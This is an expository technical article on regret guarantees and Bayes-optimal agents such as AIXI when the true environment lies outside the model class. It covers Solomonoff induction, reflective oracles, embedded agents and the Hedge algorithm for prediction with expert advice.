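# Regret instead of Bayes-optimal value when an agent's models do not include the true environment

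## Bayes-optimal value and regret

Regret measures how far a learning agent falls short of the best member of some fixed set of alternatives. Learning theorists use it for agents that make one decision after another without knowing how the world will respond, such as forecasters, game players and programs that learn by trial and error. The main rival standard is Bayesian optimality. The designer lists possible worlds, gives each a probability, and calls an agent optimal if it has the highest expected reward under those probabilities. The theorems that tie Bayesian optimality to actual success assume that the real world is on the list. Regret guarantees can hold without this assumption, but they ensure only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best alternative, which may itself do poorly.

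### The agent, the environment and the mixture

Both standards use the same setup. In each round $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, draws this as two machines joined by two tapes, with each machine reading what the other writes. The history before round $t$ is the list $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$.

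A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each next action, and an environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each next percept. Both may depend on the entire past, so an environment can be a chess opponent with a long memory or a slot machine with none. An environment is reactive if its later behaviour depends on the agent's earlier actions. A chess opponent is reactive, but the weather is not, because a forecaster's predictions do not affect it.

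A policy and an environment together determine how likely every history is, and so they determine an expected total reward. This is the value of the policy in that environment:

$$V_\nu^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma_t\, r_t\Big]$$

The number $\gamma_t$ is the weight of a reward in round $t$. These weights can equal one up to a final round $m$ and zero afterwards, or they can shrink over infinitely many rounds, provided their sum is finite.

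If the agent's designer knew the true environment, usually written $\mu$, the best policy would simply be the one with the highest value in $\mu$. Usually nobody knows it. The Bayesian response is to fix a finite or countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments, give each candidate $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w_\nu$ so that the weights sum to one, and take the average:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

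Here $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1, \dots, e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$. The average $\xi$ is the Bayes mixture. Because it averages the probabilities of whole sequences, the influence of each candidate changes as evidence comes in. After $t$ steps, the posterior weight of $\nu$ is $w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) / \xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$.

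A Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ has the highest value under the mixture, $V_\xi^{\pi_\xi} = \max_\pi V_\xi^\pi$. It plans over the whole future, so it will give up some reward now for an experiment whenever the information is expected, under the mixture, to increase later reward by more than the amount given up.

Much of the theory rests on one identity, which Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls crucial:

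$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, V_\nu^\pi$$

The value of a policy under the mixture $\xi$ is the prior-weighted average of its values in the individual candidate environments. Given the history so far, a policy chooses each action with the same probability in every candidate environment, so the probability of a complete history under $\xi$ is the prior-weighted average of its probabilities under the candidates. Multiplying each complete history's probability by its total reward and summing over all histories gives the same weighted average for the values.

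So $\pi_\xi$ has the highest prior-weighted average value over the class. It is also Pareto optimal: no other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and strictly better in one, because such a policy would have a higher weighted average. But Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so there the property does not distinguish good policies from bad ones.

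### What realizability adds

Nothing so far depends on what the world is actually like. The link comes from realizability, the assumption that the true environment $\mu$ is a member of $\mathcal{M}$. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of those terms is now $w_\mu \mu$, so

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;\geq\; w_\mu\, \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

for every sequence of actions and percepts. Whatever probability the truth gives to an event, the mixture gives at least the fraction $w_\mu$ of it. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins from 1962, this is enough for learning. With probability one, the mixture's predictions about the rest of the history converge to the true ones. Leike carries this over to value: for any fixed policy, the difference between its future value under the mixture and its future value in the true environment goes to zero along the history that the policy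 generates.

The last condition matters because the agent learns what its own policy is worth, but may not learn what would have happened had it acted otherwise, since it never sees those results. If the mixture undervalues an untried course of action, the agent may never try it and so never get the evidence to correct the error. The agent can therefore make poor choices permanently even if it accurately predicts the history that occurs.

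Hutter's self-optimizing theorem gives a condition under which this does not happen. A policy is self-optimizing for a class if, in every environment of the class, its average reward per round approaches the best average that any policy could reach there. If any self-optimizing policy exists for $\mathcal{M}$, then the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing too. Strictly, this version of the theorem concerns a sequence of Bayes-optimal policies, one for each final round $m$, as $m$ grows.

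The proof takes three steps. Write $V_\nu^*$ for the highest value that any policy attains in $\nu$, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that the theorem assumes to exist. Then

$$w_\mu\big(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\big) \;\leq\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_\xi}\big) \;\leq\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\big)$$

The first inequality holds because the sum on its right includes the term on its left and has no negative terms. The second holds because $\pi_\xi$ maximizes the weighted average of values, so its weighted shortfall is the smallest possible. Dividing by $w_\mu$ bounds the agent's shortfall in the true environment by $1/w_\mu$ times the average shortfall of $\tilde\pi$. If the per-round shortfall of $\tilde\pi$ goes to zero in every environment, the per-round shortfall of $\pi_\xi$ in $\mu$ also goes to zero.

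The factor $1/w_\mu$ does not matter in the limit, but it can make the bound enormous before then. If the prior gave the true environment a probability of one in a million, the bound is a million times the average shortfall of $\tilde\pi$, and it may be vacuous for any ordinary number of rounds.

Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy keeps returning to every state. A suitable $\tilde\pi$ acts at random for roughly the first $m^{2/3}$ of $m$ rounds, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best plan for those estimates. Its shortfall per round shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$, and for a finite class the Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well up to a constant.

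Other classes admit no self-optimizing policy, for instance because they contain traps, which are mistakes that no later action can undo. Realizability alone is therefore not enough to guarantee convergence to optimal value. Leike reports Orseau's result that for any class containing all computable environments, no Bayes-optimal policy converges to optimal value in every member. At some point the agent settles for its current strategy and stops exploring, and some environment in the class changes for the better after that. In the version of the theorem with discounted future reward, the comparison policies must also come close to optimal value on the history that the Bayes-optimal policy produces in the true environment, rather than on their own histories. Leike describes this requirement as a source of great confusion.

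### When the true environment is missing

Suppose now that $\mu$ is not in $\mathcal{M}$. The mixture still exists, $V_\xi^\pi$ is still the weighted average of the candidate values, and some policy still maximizes it. But there is no weight $w_\mu$, so the lower bound on $\xi$ cannot be derived, and the proof of the self-optimizing theorem cannot isolate a term for the true environment. No theorem then relates the mixture value to the reward the agent receives.

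One reply is to make the class so large that assuming it contains the true environment hardly matters. Leike does this with the class of all computable environments, and the assumption seems reasonable as a claim about physics. But the Bayes-optimal agent for that class is incomputable, so any agent that can run has to use a smaller class, which may not contain the true environment. Another reply, which Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, is to treat a mixture as a practical way of pooling predictions without supposing that any of the candidates is true. This is coherent, but it leaves open what the pooled prediction is good for.

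For example, suppose an agent guesses a coin toss in every round and earns one point for each correct guess. Its model class contains two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one that lands heads with probability 0.8, with prior weights 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The actual tosses alternate between heads and tails forever, starting with heads.

After any even number of tosses, the agent has seen equally many heads and tails. This record is equally probable under both coins, so the posterior weights are back at 0.6 and 0.4, and the mixture gives heads a probability of $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.44$. The Bayes-optimal guess is tails, but the toss comes up heads. The extra head multiplies the odds for the second coin by four, so the posterior weights become 3/11 and 8/11, and the probability of heads rises to about 0.64. The agent then guesses heads, but the toss comes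 up tails.

This repeats forever, so the agent guesses wrong in every round and averages 0 points, even though it follows the mixture perfectly. Its mixture value over a long run is still close to 0.8 points per round, because if either coin were the real one, the agent would soon identify it and guess right four times in five.

Realizability fixes this. Suppose we add the alternating sequence to the class with a weight of only 0.01 and scale down the other two weights to make room. The agent now guesses wrong in the first four rounds and right in all the others. The lower bound on $\xi$ limits how many mistakes it can make. Each wrong guess means that the mixture gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, but the mixture's probability for the whole true sequence is always at least 0.01. Seven wrong guesses would reduce that probability to at most 1/128, which is less than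 0.01, so the agent can make at most six.

### The general form of regret

Without the extra candidate, one would still like to say that the agent did badly, and to say it without assuming anything about where the sequence came from. Regret provides a way. In terms of losses, where lower is better, it has the form

$$\text{regret}_T = L_T(\text{agent}) - \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} L_T(c)$$

where $L_T$ is the total loss over $T$ rounds and $\mathcal{C}$ is the comparator class, a set of predictors, actions or policies. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

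*Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) compares the two standards. A Bayesian agent starts from a class of models of the environment, and its guarantees usually assume that one of them is true. An agent built on prediction with expert advice instead uses a class of decision-makers, called experts. Its guarantees are agnostic, meaning that they assume nothing about the environment. They hold in the worst case, but only relative to the best expert in the class.

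Every notion of regret fixes two things, one of which is the comparator class. This class cannot contain every predictor if a guarantee of sublinear regret is to hold in every world. For any predictor of binary sequences, Leike describes a sequence in which each symbol is one to which the predictor gave probability one half or less. The predictor errs on this sequence at least half the time on average, while a predictor that always outputs the sequence's next symbol never errs. So for any agent, regret against the class of all predictors is linear in some world.

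A definition of regret must also fix the history on which comparators are judged. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) let the loss in round $t$ depend on all actions so far, $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$. For a comparator with actions $y_1, \dots, y_T$, external regret uses the loss $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_t)$ in each round, which keeps the agent's own past actions and replaces only the current one. Policy regret uses $f_t(y_1, \dots, y_t)$, the loss the agent would have had if it had followed the comparator from the start. The two are equal whenever the loss depends only on the current action.

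The self-optimizing theorem can be read as a statement about regret. The comparators are all policies, each judged on the history it would itself produce, and the true environment $\mu$ is assumed to be in $\mathcal{M}$. For undiscounted reward, regret in $\mu$ is then $V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}$. The theorem guarantees that this regret is sublinear for every $\mu \in \mathcal{M}$ if some single policy achieves sublinear regret in every environment in $\mathcal{M}$. Agnostic guarantees restrict the comparators instead of the environment.

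In the coin example, the guesses do not influence the tosses, so external and policy regret are equal. The comparators are the two constant guessers, "always heads" and "always tails", which are the best policies for the two coins in the agent's original model class. Over an even number $T$ of rounds, each comparator is wrong $T/2$ times and the Bayes-optimal agent is wrong $T$ times, so the agent's regret is $T/2$, which is linear in $T$. An agent that ignores the record and guesses heads or tails with equal probability is wrong $T/2$ times on average, so its expected regret against the same comparators is zero. Adding a third comparator that alternates, starting with heads, raises the random guesser's expected regret to $T/2$, although its guesses and losses are unchanged.

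## A Bayesian agent in a world outside its class

The Bayes-optimal agent in the coin example guessed wrong in every round because neither of its two candidate coins alternated. This is unsurprising with so small a class, but even an agent that does well throughout a much richer class may not act sensibly in worlds just outside it. A Bayesian can avoid some of these failures with a better policy or prior, and others by enlarging the class, though a larger class makes the agent harder to compute.

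### Low regret inside the class, high regret outside

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in each round and then observes a 0 or a 1. Action X always gives a loss of 0 and action Y always gives a loss of 1, and the agent knows this. The agent's class consists of all bandits, which are environments where the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the current action. The agent doesn't need to learn anything to choose well, since X is always better.

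Now take the following policy. Play Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and after the first departure from that pattern play X for ever. In a bandit, the observations that follow Y are independent draws with some fixed probability $q$ of a 0, and such draws soon break the pattern. The expected number of rounds in which the policy plays Y is

$$1 + q + q(1-q) + q^2(1-q) + \dots = \frac{1+q}{1-q(1-q)}$$

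which stays below 2.2 for every $q$. So the policy's expected regret never exceeds 2.2 in any bandit, however long the run. But if the world really does produce 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever, the policy plays Y for ever, and its regret grows by one in every round.

Adding a little noise to the sequence would not help the agent. A variant of the policy could allow up to $\sqrt{n}$ immediate repetitions in the first $n$ observations before switching to X. Independent draws repeat the previous symbol at least half the time on average, so this policy's regret is also bounded in every bandit.

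Enlarging the class can move the flaw to another sequence without removing it. If the class contains every environment with finitely many hidden states in which some policy leads from any state to any other, it includes a two-state machine that produces 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. A policy that plays Y on that sequence then has linear regret inside the class. But the flaw can reappear on, for instance, the sequence with a 1 in round $n$ if $n$ is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square) and a 0 otherwise, which begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. A process with finitely many states can give a single infinite sequence positive probability only if the sequence eventually repeats itself, and this one never does. In every environment of the larger class, the probability that the observations still match this sequence therefore goes to zero, and so does the average loss per round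 of a policy that plays Y until they stop matching.

Enlarging the class further would still leave some sequences out, because a countable class can give positive probability to only countably many individual sequences. This would hardly matter if the omitted sequence looked like random noise, since the world would be very unlikely to produce it. The square-free numbers are a problem because they follow a short rule, and a world outside the class might well follow such a rule.

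Nobody would design such a policy on purpose, and ordinary training seems unlikely to produce one. The examples show only that low regret inside a class does not imply tolerable behaviour outside it. A Bayes-optimal policy does not have this particular flaw as long as some candidate, such as a fair coin, gives every finite sequence positive probability, because playing X instead of Y after any history then lowers the expected loss under the mixture. This remains true even if the observations carry losses of their own, provided that every candidate environment is non-reactive.

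Without that proviso, even the Bayes-optimal policy can go wrong. Suppose an observation of 1 now carries a penalty of 10 and the prior gives some weight to environments in which playing Y leads to more 0s later. The true environment is non-reactive, so X is still best. However, its observations spell out a message in Morse code saying that if the agent plays Y until round 1,000, it will then get 1,000 observations of 0. The agent does so, but the promised 0s don't come. A new message makes the same offer for round 10,000, then another for round 100,000.

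Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose that almost all the prior weight on seeing Morse code belongs to environments in which one of these offers is genuine, so that each new offer has a posterior probability of at least one half of being genuine. Rewards and losses shrink by a factor $\gamma$ per round, and each Y in round $t$ reduces reward by 1 and, if the offer is genuine, prevents a loss of 10 in about round $10t$. The agent then complies as long as $5\gamma^{9t} > 1$, or until about round $0.18/(1-\gamma)$. Those rounds carry about 16% of the total discount weight, however close $\gamma$ is to one, so the average regret does not vanish. Yet no candidate environment contains a trap, since each offer concerns only a finite stretch of time, and the Bayes-optimal policy learns to act well in every environment of the class.

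This example needs an unusual prior, because a prior that favours simple environments should give about equal weight to a world in which the message is true and a world in which the opposite is true. Versions of all three examples also arise for agents that use credal sets, which are sets of distributions that the agent considers possible without assigning them weights.

### Ordinary priors in misspecified classification

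Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, found a failure that does not depend on an odd prior or on actions. The learner predicts a label, 0 or 1, from an input, and its examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It has a prior over a countable list of classifiers, which are rules that assign a label to every input.

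A classifier does not give probabilities, so Bayes' rule cannot apply to it directly. A common conversion adds a noise rate $\theta$ and treats the classifier as wrong with probability $\theta$ at every input. The learner then puts a prior on both the classifiers and $\theta$ and computes a posterior. If the real error rate varies from input to input, no combination of classifier and noise rate matches the true distribution.

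Grünwald and Langford construct one good classifier $c_0$, with error rate $\mu$, and infinitely many bad ones $c_1, c_2, \dots$, each with the higher error rate $\mu'$. The bad classifiers are always right on easy examples and guess independently of each other on hard ones. If $\mu = 0.2$ and $\mu' = 0.3$, and guesses are right half the time, then 60% of the examples are hard.

After $m$ examples, about $0.6m$ have been hard, and a given bad classifier has guessed all of them correctly with probability $2^{-0.6m}$. Among the first $2^{0.6m}$ or so bad classifiers, there is probably one that has made no mistake at all. The theorem covers priors with heavy tails, in which the weight of the $k$-th classifier falls roughly like $1/k$. The lucky classifier therefore starts with a weight of about $2^{-0.6m}$ and fits the labels perfectly. The good classifier starts with a fixed weight, but it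 has been wrong a fifth of the time, so it gives the observed labels a probability of only about $2^{-0.72m}$. The exponent is the binary entropy

$$H(\mu) = -\mu \log_2 \mu - (1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu)$$

at $\mu = 0.2$. The posterior favours the lucky classifier by a factor of about $2^{0.12m}$, although it will be wrong on 30% of new examples. More data will expose it, but by then another classifier further down the list will have been just as lucky.

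The same thing happens whenever $\mu'$ is less than $H(\mu)/2$. The gap between the two error rates is largest when $\mu = 0.2$, where it can come close to 0.16. The theorem covers the single most probable classifier, the posterior-weighted vote of all classifiers, and a standard version of minimum description length, which chooses the classifier that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the labels. Grünwald and Langford also show that, in the long run, the Bayesian vote is wrong on at most a fraction $H(\mu)$ of its predictions, a bound that is better than coin-tossing only if $\mu$ is below about 0.11.

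A learner that departs from Bayes' rule can avoid the problem. One consistent method uses the Occam's Razor bound, an upper limit on a classifier's true error rate that depends on its errors so far, its prior weight and the number of examples. With enough examples, choosing the classifier with the lowest bound brings the error rate as close as desired to the best in the class, for every prior that gives each classifier some weight and for every distribution of examples. This guarantee is agnostic, but it requires independent examples.

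Grünwald later proposed a fix that stays closer to Bayes. The learner raises each likelihood to a power $\eta$ between zero and one, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior, so the data count for less. In the example above, $\eta = 1/2$ reduces the good classifier's penalty from 0.72 to 0.36 bits per example. The lucky classifier's penalty stays at 0.6 because it comes from the prior, and every other bad classifier has a penalty of at least about 0.41, so the good classifier is again the most probable. But the right $\eta$ depends on how the model is wrong, so the method has to estimate it from the data.

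### Bad priors over a class that contains the truth

An unlucky prior can make a Bayesian agent act badly even if its class contains the true environment. The standard example is AIXI, Hutter's name for the Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains all computable environments. Its prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and a program's length depends on which universal Turing machine is used, much as it depends on the programming language. For pure prediction, changing the machine changes the bounds on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

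Their first construction makes the agent indifferent among its actions. Suppose the agent cares only about the first $m$ rounds and has two actions, 0 and 1. A new machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask, flips the agent's action in round $t$ whenever the $t$-th bit of the mask is 1, and runs the rest of the program as before. All $2^m$ masks have equal weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of percepts when averaged over the masks. Every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since all its programs are longer than $m$ bits and it has to change whenever the agent's lifetime does.

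A dogmatic prior can be built for any computable policy $\pi$. It gives every computable environment positive weight, but puts most of the weight on environments in which any departure from $\pi$ brings zero reward forever. AIXI then follows $\pi$ as long as the reward it expects from doing so is not too close to zero. If the true environment does not punish departures, AIXI never learns this, because it never departs from $\pi$, and its regret may grow linearly.

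The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure's prior differs from AIXI's own, and that for any computable policy some prior gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Extra exploration can reduce the harm from a bad prior, but the agent then no longer simply maximizes its expected reward under the mixture.

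### Patterns in an otherwise arbitrary sequence

For prediction without actions, the case for a very large class is much better. As long as the truth belongs to the class, *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* gives a reason not to fear its size: some prior lets a Bayesian predictor match any other predictor up to a term of order $\log n$. The largest class in common use belongs to Solomonoff induction, which gives a binary string $x$ the weight

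$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal machine and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. It is, up to a constant factor, a Bayes mixture over all computable sources. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) uses the term "universally reliable" for a predictor that converges to the right predictions on every computable pattern, and $M$ meets this standard. If a program of $k$ bits produces the whole sequence, the sum of all its prediction errors is at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant.

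But part of a world can follow a computable rule even when the whole is incomputable. Suppose that in a sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits. Yet the whole sequence may be incomputable. If so, it lies outside the class and the usual theorem does not apply. The same difficulty arises in classification, where the labels may follow a simple rule even though the process that produces the inputs is unknown.

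Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that Solomonoff induction learns such rules if its predictions are normalized. Some programs stop or run for ever without producing another bit, so $M(x0) + M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$. The normalized predictor therefore divides by $M(x0) + M(x1)$. Suppose a program that always halts either predicts the next bit correctly or declines to predict. Then, on the bits it does predict, the normalized probability of the correct bit converges to one. Without normalization, this convergence can fail even for repeated bits, because too much of the weight may go to programs that produce nothing further.

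In the proof, let $x$ be the past, $b$ the bit that the rule requires next and $\bar b$ the other bit. A machine can run every program and halt it right after the first bit that breaks the rule, making each program that breaks the rule print one finite string and stop. Therefore $M(x\bar b)$ is at most a constant times $m(x\bar b)$, the weight of the programs that print exactly $x\bar b$ and halt. Flipping the last bit of a string changes this weight by at most a constant factor, so $m(x\bar b)$ is comparable to $m(xb)$. Along any infinite sequence, the programs that print exactly the string so far and halt have a vanishing share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with it, so the probability of the wrong bit goes to zero.

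That last step relied on an unpublished result, and it gave no rate of convergence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, supplied a different proof with rates. For a rule with a program of $k$ bits, the total error on the bits it fixes among the first $N$ is at most of order

$$k^2\, 2^k \log^2 N\, \log^2 \log N$$

so the predictor's regret against the rule is sublinear, whatever the other bits are. The factor $2^k$ makes the bound very weak for complicated rules, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether it is necessary. They also proved that the total error can grow without limit, even for repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues had suggested that the complexity of the rule might bound the sum, as it does for a fully computable sequence, and this rules that out.

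Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider someone who records each day whether the sun has risen and also receives a bit from a black box. For some sequences of black-box bits, the predictor's probability that the sun will rise tomorrow converges to one, yet the product of these daily probabilities is zero. Such a person would be confident each day that the sun will rise tomorrow, and equally confident that it will one day fail to rise. The black box resembles the Morse-code sender but is much less dangerous, because these sequences have probability zero under every computable distribution and the daily predictions still converge.

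The divergence goes away if the predictor does not predict the arbitrary inputs. A mixture can take the inputs as given and assign probabilities only to the labels, just as AIXI's mixture takes actions as given. If a $k$-bit program computes the labels from the inputs, the mixture gives the whole sequence of labels a probability of at least $2^{-k}$, up to a constant factor, for any inputs. The argument that limited the number of wrong guesses in the coin example then bounds the total error by $k\ln 2$ plus a constant. The predictor must know in advance which bits are inputs. The bound holds because the class contains the rule for the labels and no longer has to model the inputs, which makes the problem realizable.

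### Noisy patterns and reflective oracles

Lattimore and colleagues left open whether ordinary Solomonoff induction still learns the rule when it is noisy, for instance when each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8, independently of everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still listed this as an open problem and thought a positive answer unlikely. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that a modified form of Solomonoff induction does learn noisy rules. The question remains open for the ordinary form.

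The obvious proof shows what the modification has to achieve. It uses a hybrid hypothesis that gives each even bit the correct probabilities and each odd bit the probabilities the predictor gives it. If the hybrid belonged to the predictor's class, the predictor's logarithmic loss would exceed the hybrid's by at most a constant. The two losses are equal on the odd bits, so the predictor's extra loss on the even bits would also be at most that constant.

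Ordinary Solomonoff induction does not guarantee that the hybrid is in the class. The predictor's conditional probabilities are only limit computable, so a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value but cannot compute how close each estimate is. Giving all programs an oracle for the halting problem, which determines whether any given program halts, does not help, because the class also becomes larger and its members still cannot compute the best predictor for it.

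A reflective oracle avoids this by answering some questions at random. A program can query it about whether another program, which may also use the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller, and it may randomize if the two are equal. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either deterministic answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may randomize. If a program might never halt, the oracle also determines how to divide the missing probability between 0 and 1.

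With such an oracle, the best predictor for the class belongs to the class, and so does the hybrid. Let $\xi$ now be this predictor and $\nu$ the hybrid. Kusum's bound states that for every infinite sequence $\alpha$ and every $n$,

$$\sum_{t \le n} \ln \frac{\nu(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})}{\xi(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})} \;\le\; (K + C)\ln 2$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hybrid from the predictor's probabilities, and $C$ is a constant. On the bits that the rule leaves alone, the ratio is one and its logarithm is zero. For a deterministic rule, $\nu$ gives probability one to each selected bit, so the inequality bounds the total error on those bits. With a reflective oracle, the slow divergence that Bauwens and Kuznetsov found therefore cannot occur.

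### Agents that belong to their own worlds

AIXI is not computable, so its class excludes any world that contains a second AIXI, as well as any complete description of a world that includes AIXI itself. Reflective oracles were invented to address this problem.

Adding the missing environments one at a time does not work. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why with two players, each of whom has a class of possible policies for the other. If the second player's class lacks the first player's Bayes-optimal policy, adding it changes the second player's mixture and may change the second player's best policy. The first player's class may then lack that new policy, and adding it may change the first player's best policy, and so on. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the policies that are optimal for mixtures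 over it. Game theorists call the problem of finding such a class the grain-of-truth problem, because each player's prior must give some weight to what the others will actually do.

A class of programs with access to a reflective oracle is such a fixed point, because the Bayes-optimal agents for the class can be programs in it. Realizability therefore holds even if the world contains other such agents, and each agent's predictions converge to what the others do.

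Wyeth and Hutter examined an agent without the oracle, "joint AIXI", which uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its own actions along with its percepts. Its actions do not come from any source in the class, so they are like the arbitrary odd bits. In an environment whose percept always equals the last action, some sequence of actions prevents the unnormalized mixture from learning even this rule. The normalized mixture does learn every deterministic environment. Whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence is unknown, so the negative result may not describe its actual behaviour.

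Meulemans and colleagues build agents that predict their own actions. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself and its surroundings. The agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and so may cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. To obtain a grain of truth, they prove that a Reflective Universal Inductor exists. This is an alternative to the reflective oracle, and its class includes all computable universes and can also describe agents that use the inductor.

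These agents converge to approximate equilibria in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent has not tried. An agent with a dogmatic prior can also respond nearly optimally to its own beliefs, so a grain of truth does not guarantee low regret against the best available policy.

The enlarged class does not make the agent harder to compute. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit computable, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI with such an oracle therefore has a randomized algorithm that can run indefinitely and improve its answers. The known results for ordinary AIXI are worse, since computing its exact policy may require a limit of guesses even with an oracle for the halting problem. The reflective version still needs unbounded time, and no one can say in advance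 when its current answer will be good enough to act on, which Wyeth and Hutter call its main limitation.

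## Predicting as well as the best expert

When an agent's predictions do not affect later events, external and policy regret are equal. If the agent also sees each outcome, it can work out afterwards how any alternative would have performed. Agnostic guarantees work best under these conditions. For any finite set of experts, a simple algorithm has sublinear regret on every sequence of events, and its regret bound is close to the best possible.

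### Why the learner has to randomise

In each of $T$ rounds, $N$ experts make predictions and the learner follows one of them. It then sees the loss $\ell_t(i) \in [0,1]$ of every expert $i$ and suffers the loss of the expert it followed. The losses can be arbitrary, and an opponent may choose them. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) traces the problem to work by Hannan and Cover in the 1950s and 1960s.

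An opponent can defeat any deterministic strategy, including following whichever expert has the lowest total loss so far. Suppose the experts are "always heads" and "always tails". An opponent who knows the learner's rule can work out its next guess and make the coin land the other way. The learner is then wrong in all $T$ rounds, while one of the two experts is right in at least half of them, so the regret is at least $T/2$. The alternating tosses in the coin example did this to the Bayes-optimal agent, which was also deterministic. At best, a deterministic learner can guarantee that it makes no more than about twice as many mistakes as the best expert.

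A learner that draws its guess at random avoids the problem as long as the opponent cannot foresee the draw. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) allows the opponent to know the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, but not the current draw. For some losses, the learner can average the experts' forecasts instead of randomising. If the experts forecast a number and the loss is the squared error, for example, the weighted average of their forecasts has a loss no higher than the weighted average of their losses.

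### The Hedge algorithm

Vovk (in 1990) and Littlestone and Warmuth (in 1994) found that a learner can do nearly as well as the best expert by shrinking each expert's weight exponentially as its losses mount up. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) credits them, together with Freund and Schapire, for the version now called Hedge. It works as follows:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
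2. In each round, follow expert $i$ with probability $p_t(i)$, its share of the total weight.
3. After seeing the losses, multiply the weight of each expert $i$ by $e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)}$, and go back to step 2.

The learning rate $\eta > 0$ determines how strongly the learner reacts to each loss. An expert $i$ with total loss $L_t(i)$ after $t$ rounds has weight $e^{-\eta L_t(i)}$.

The regret bound comes from following the total weight $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_t(i)}$, which starts at $W_0 = N$. Let $\hat\ell_t = \sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$ be the learner's expected loss in round $t$, and $\hat L_T$ the sum of these over all rounds. In one round the total weight changes by the factor

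$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_i p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)} \;\leq\; e^{-\eta \hat\ell_t + \eta^2/8}$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the average of an exponential when the quantity in the exponent has a limited range. Multiplying the factors for all rounds gives $W_T \leq N e^{-\eta \hat L_T + \eta^2 T/8}$. The total weight is also at least the weight of the best expert, so $W_T \geq e^{-\eta \min_i L_T(i)}$. Combining these two bounds, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

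$$\hat L_T - \min_i L_T(i) \;\leq\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

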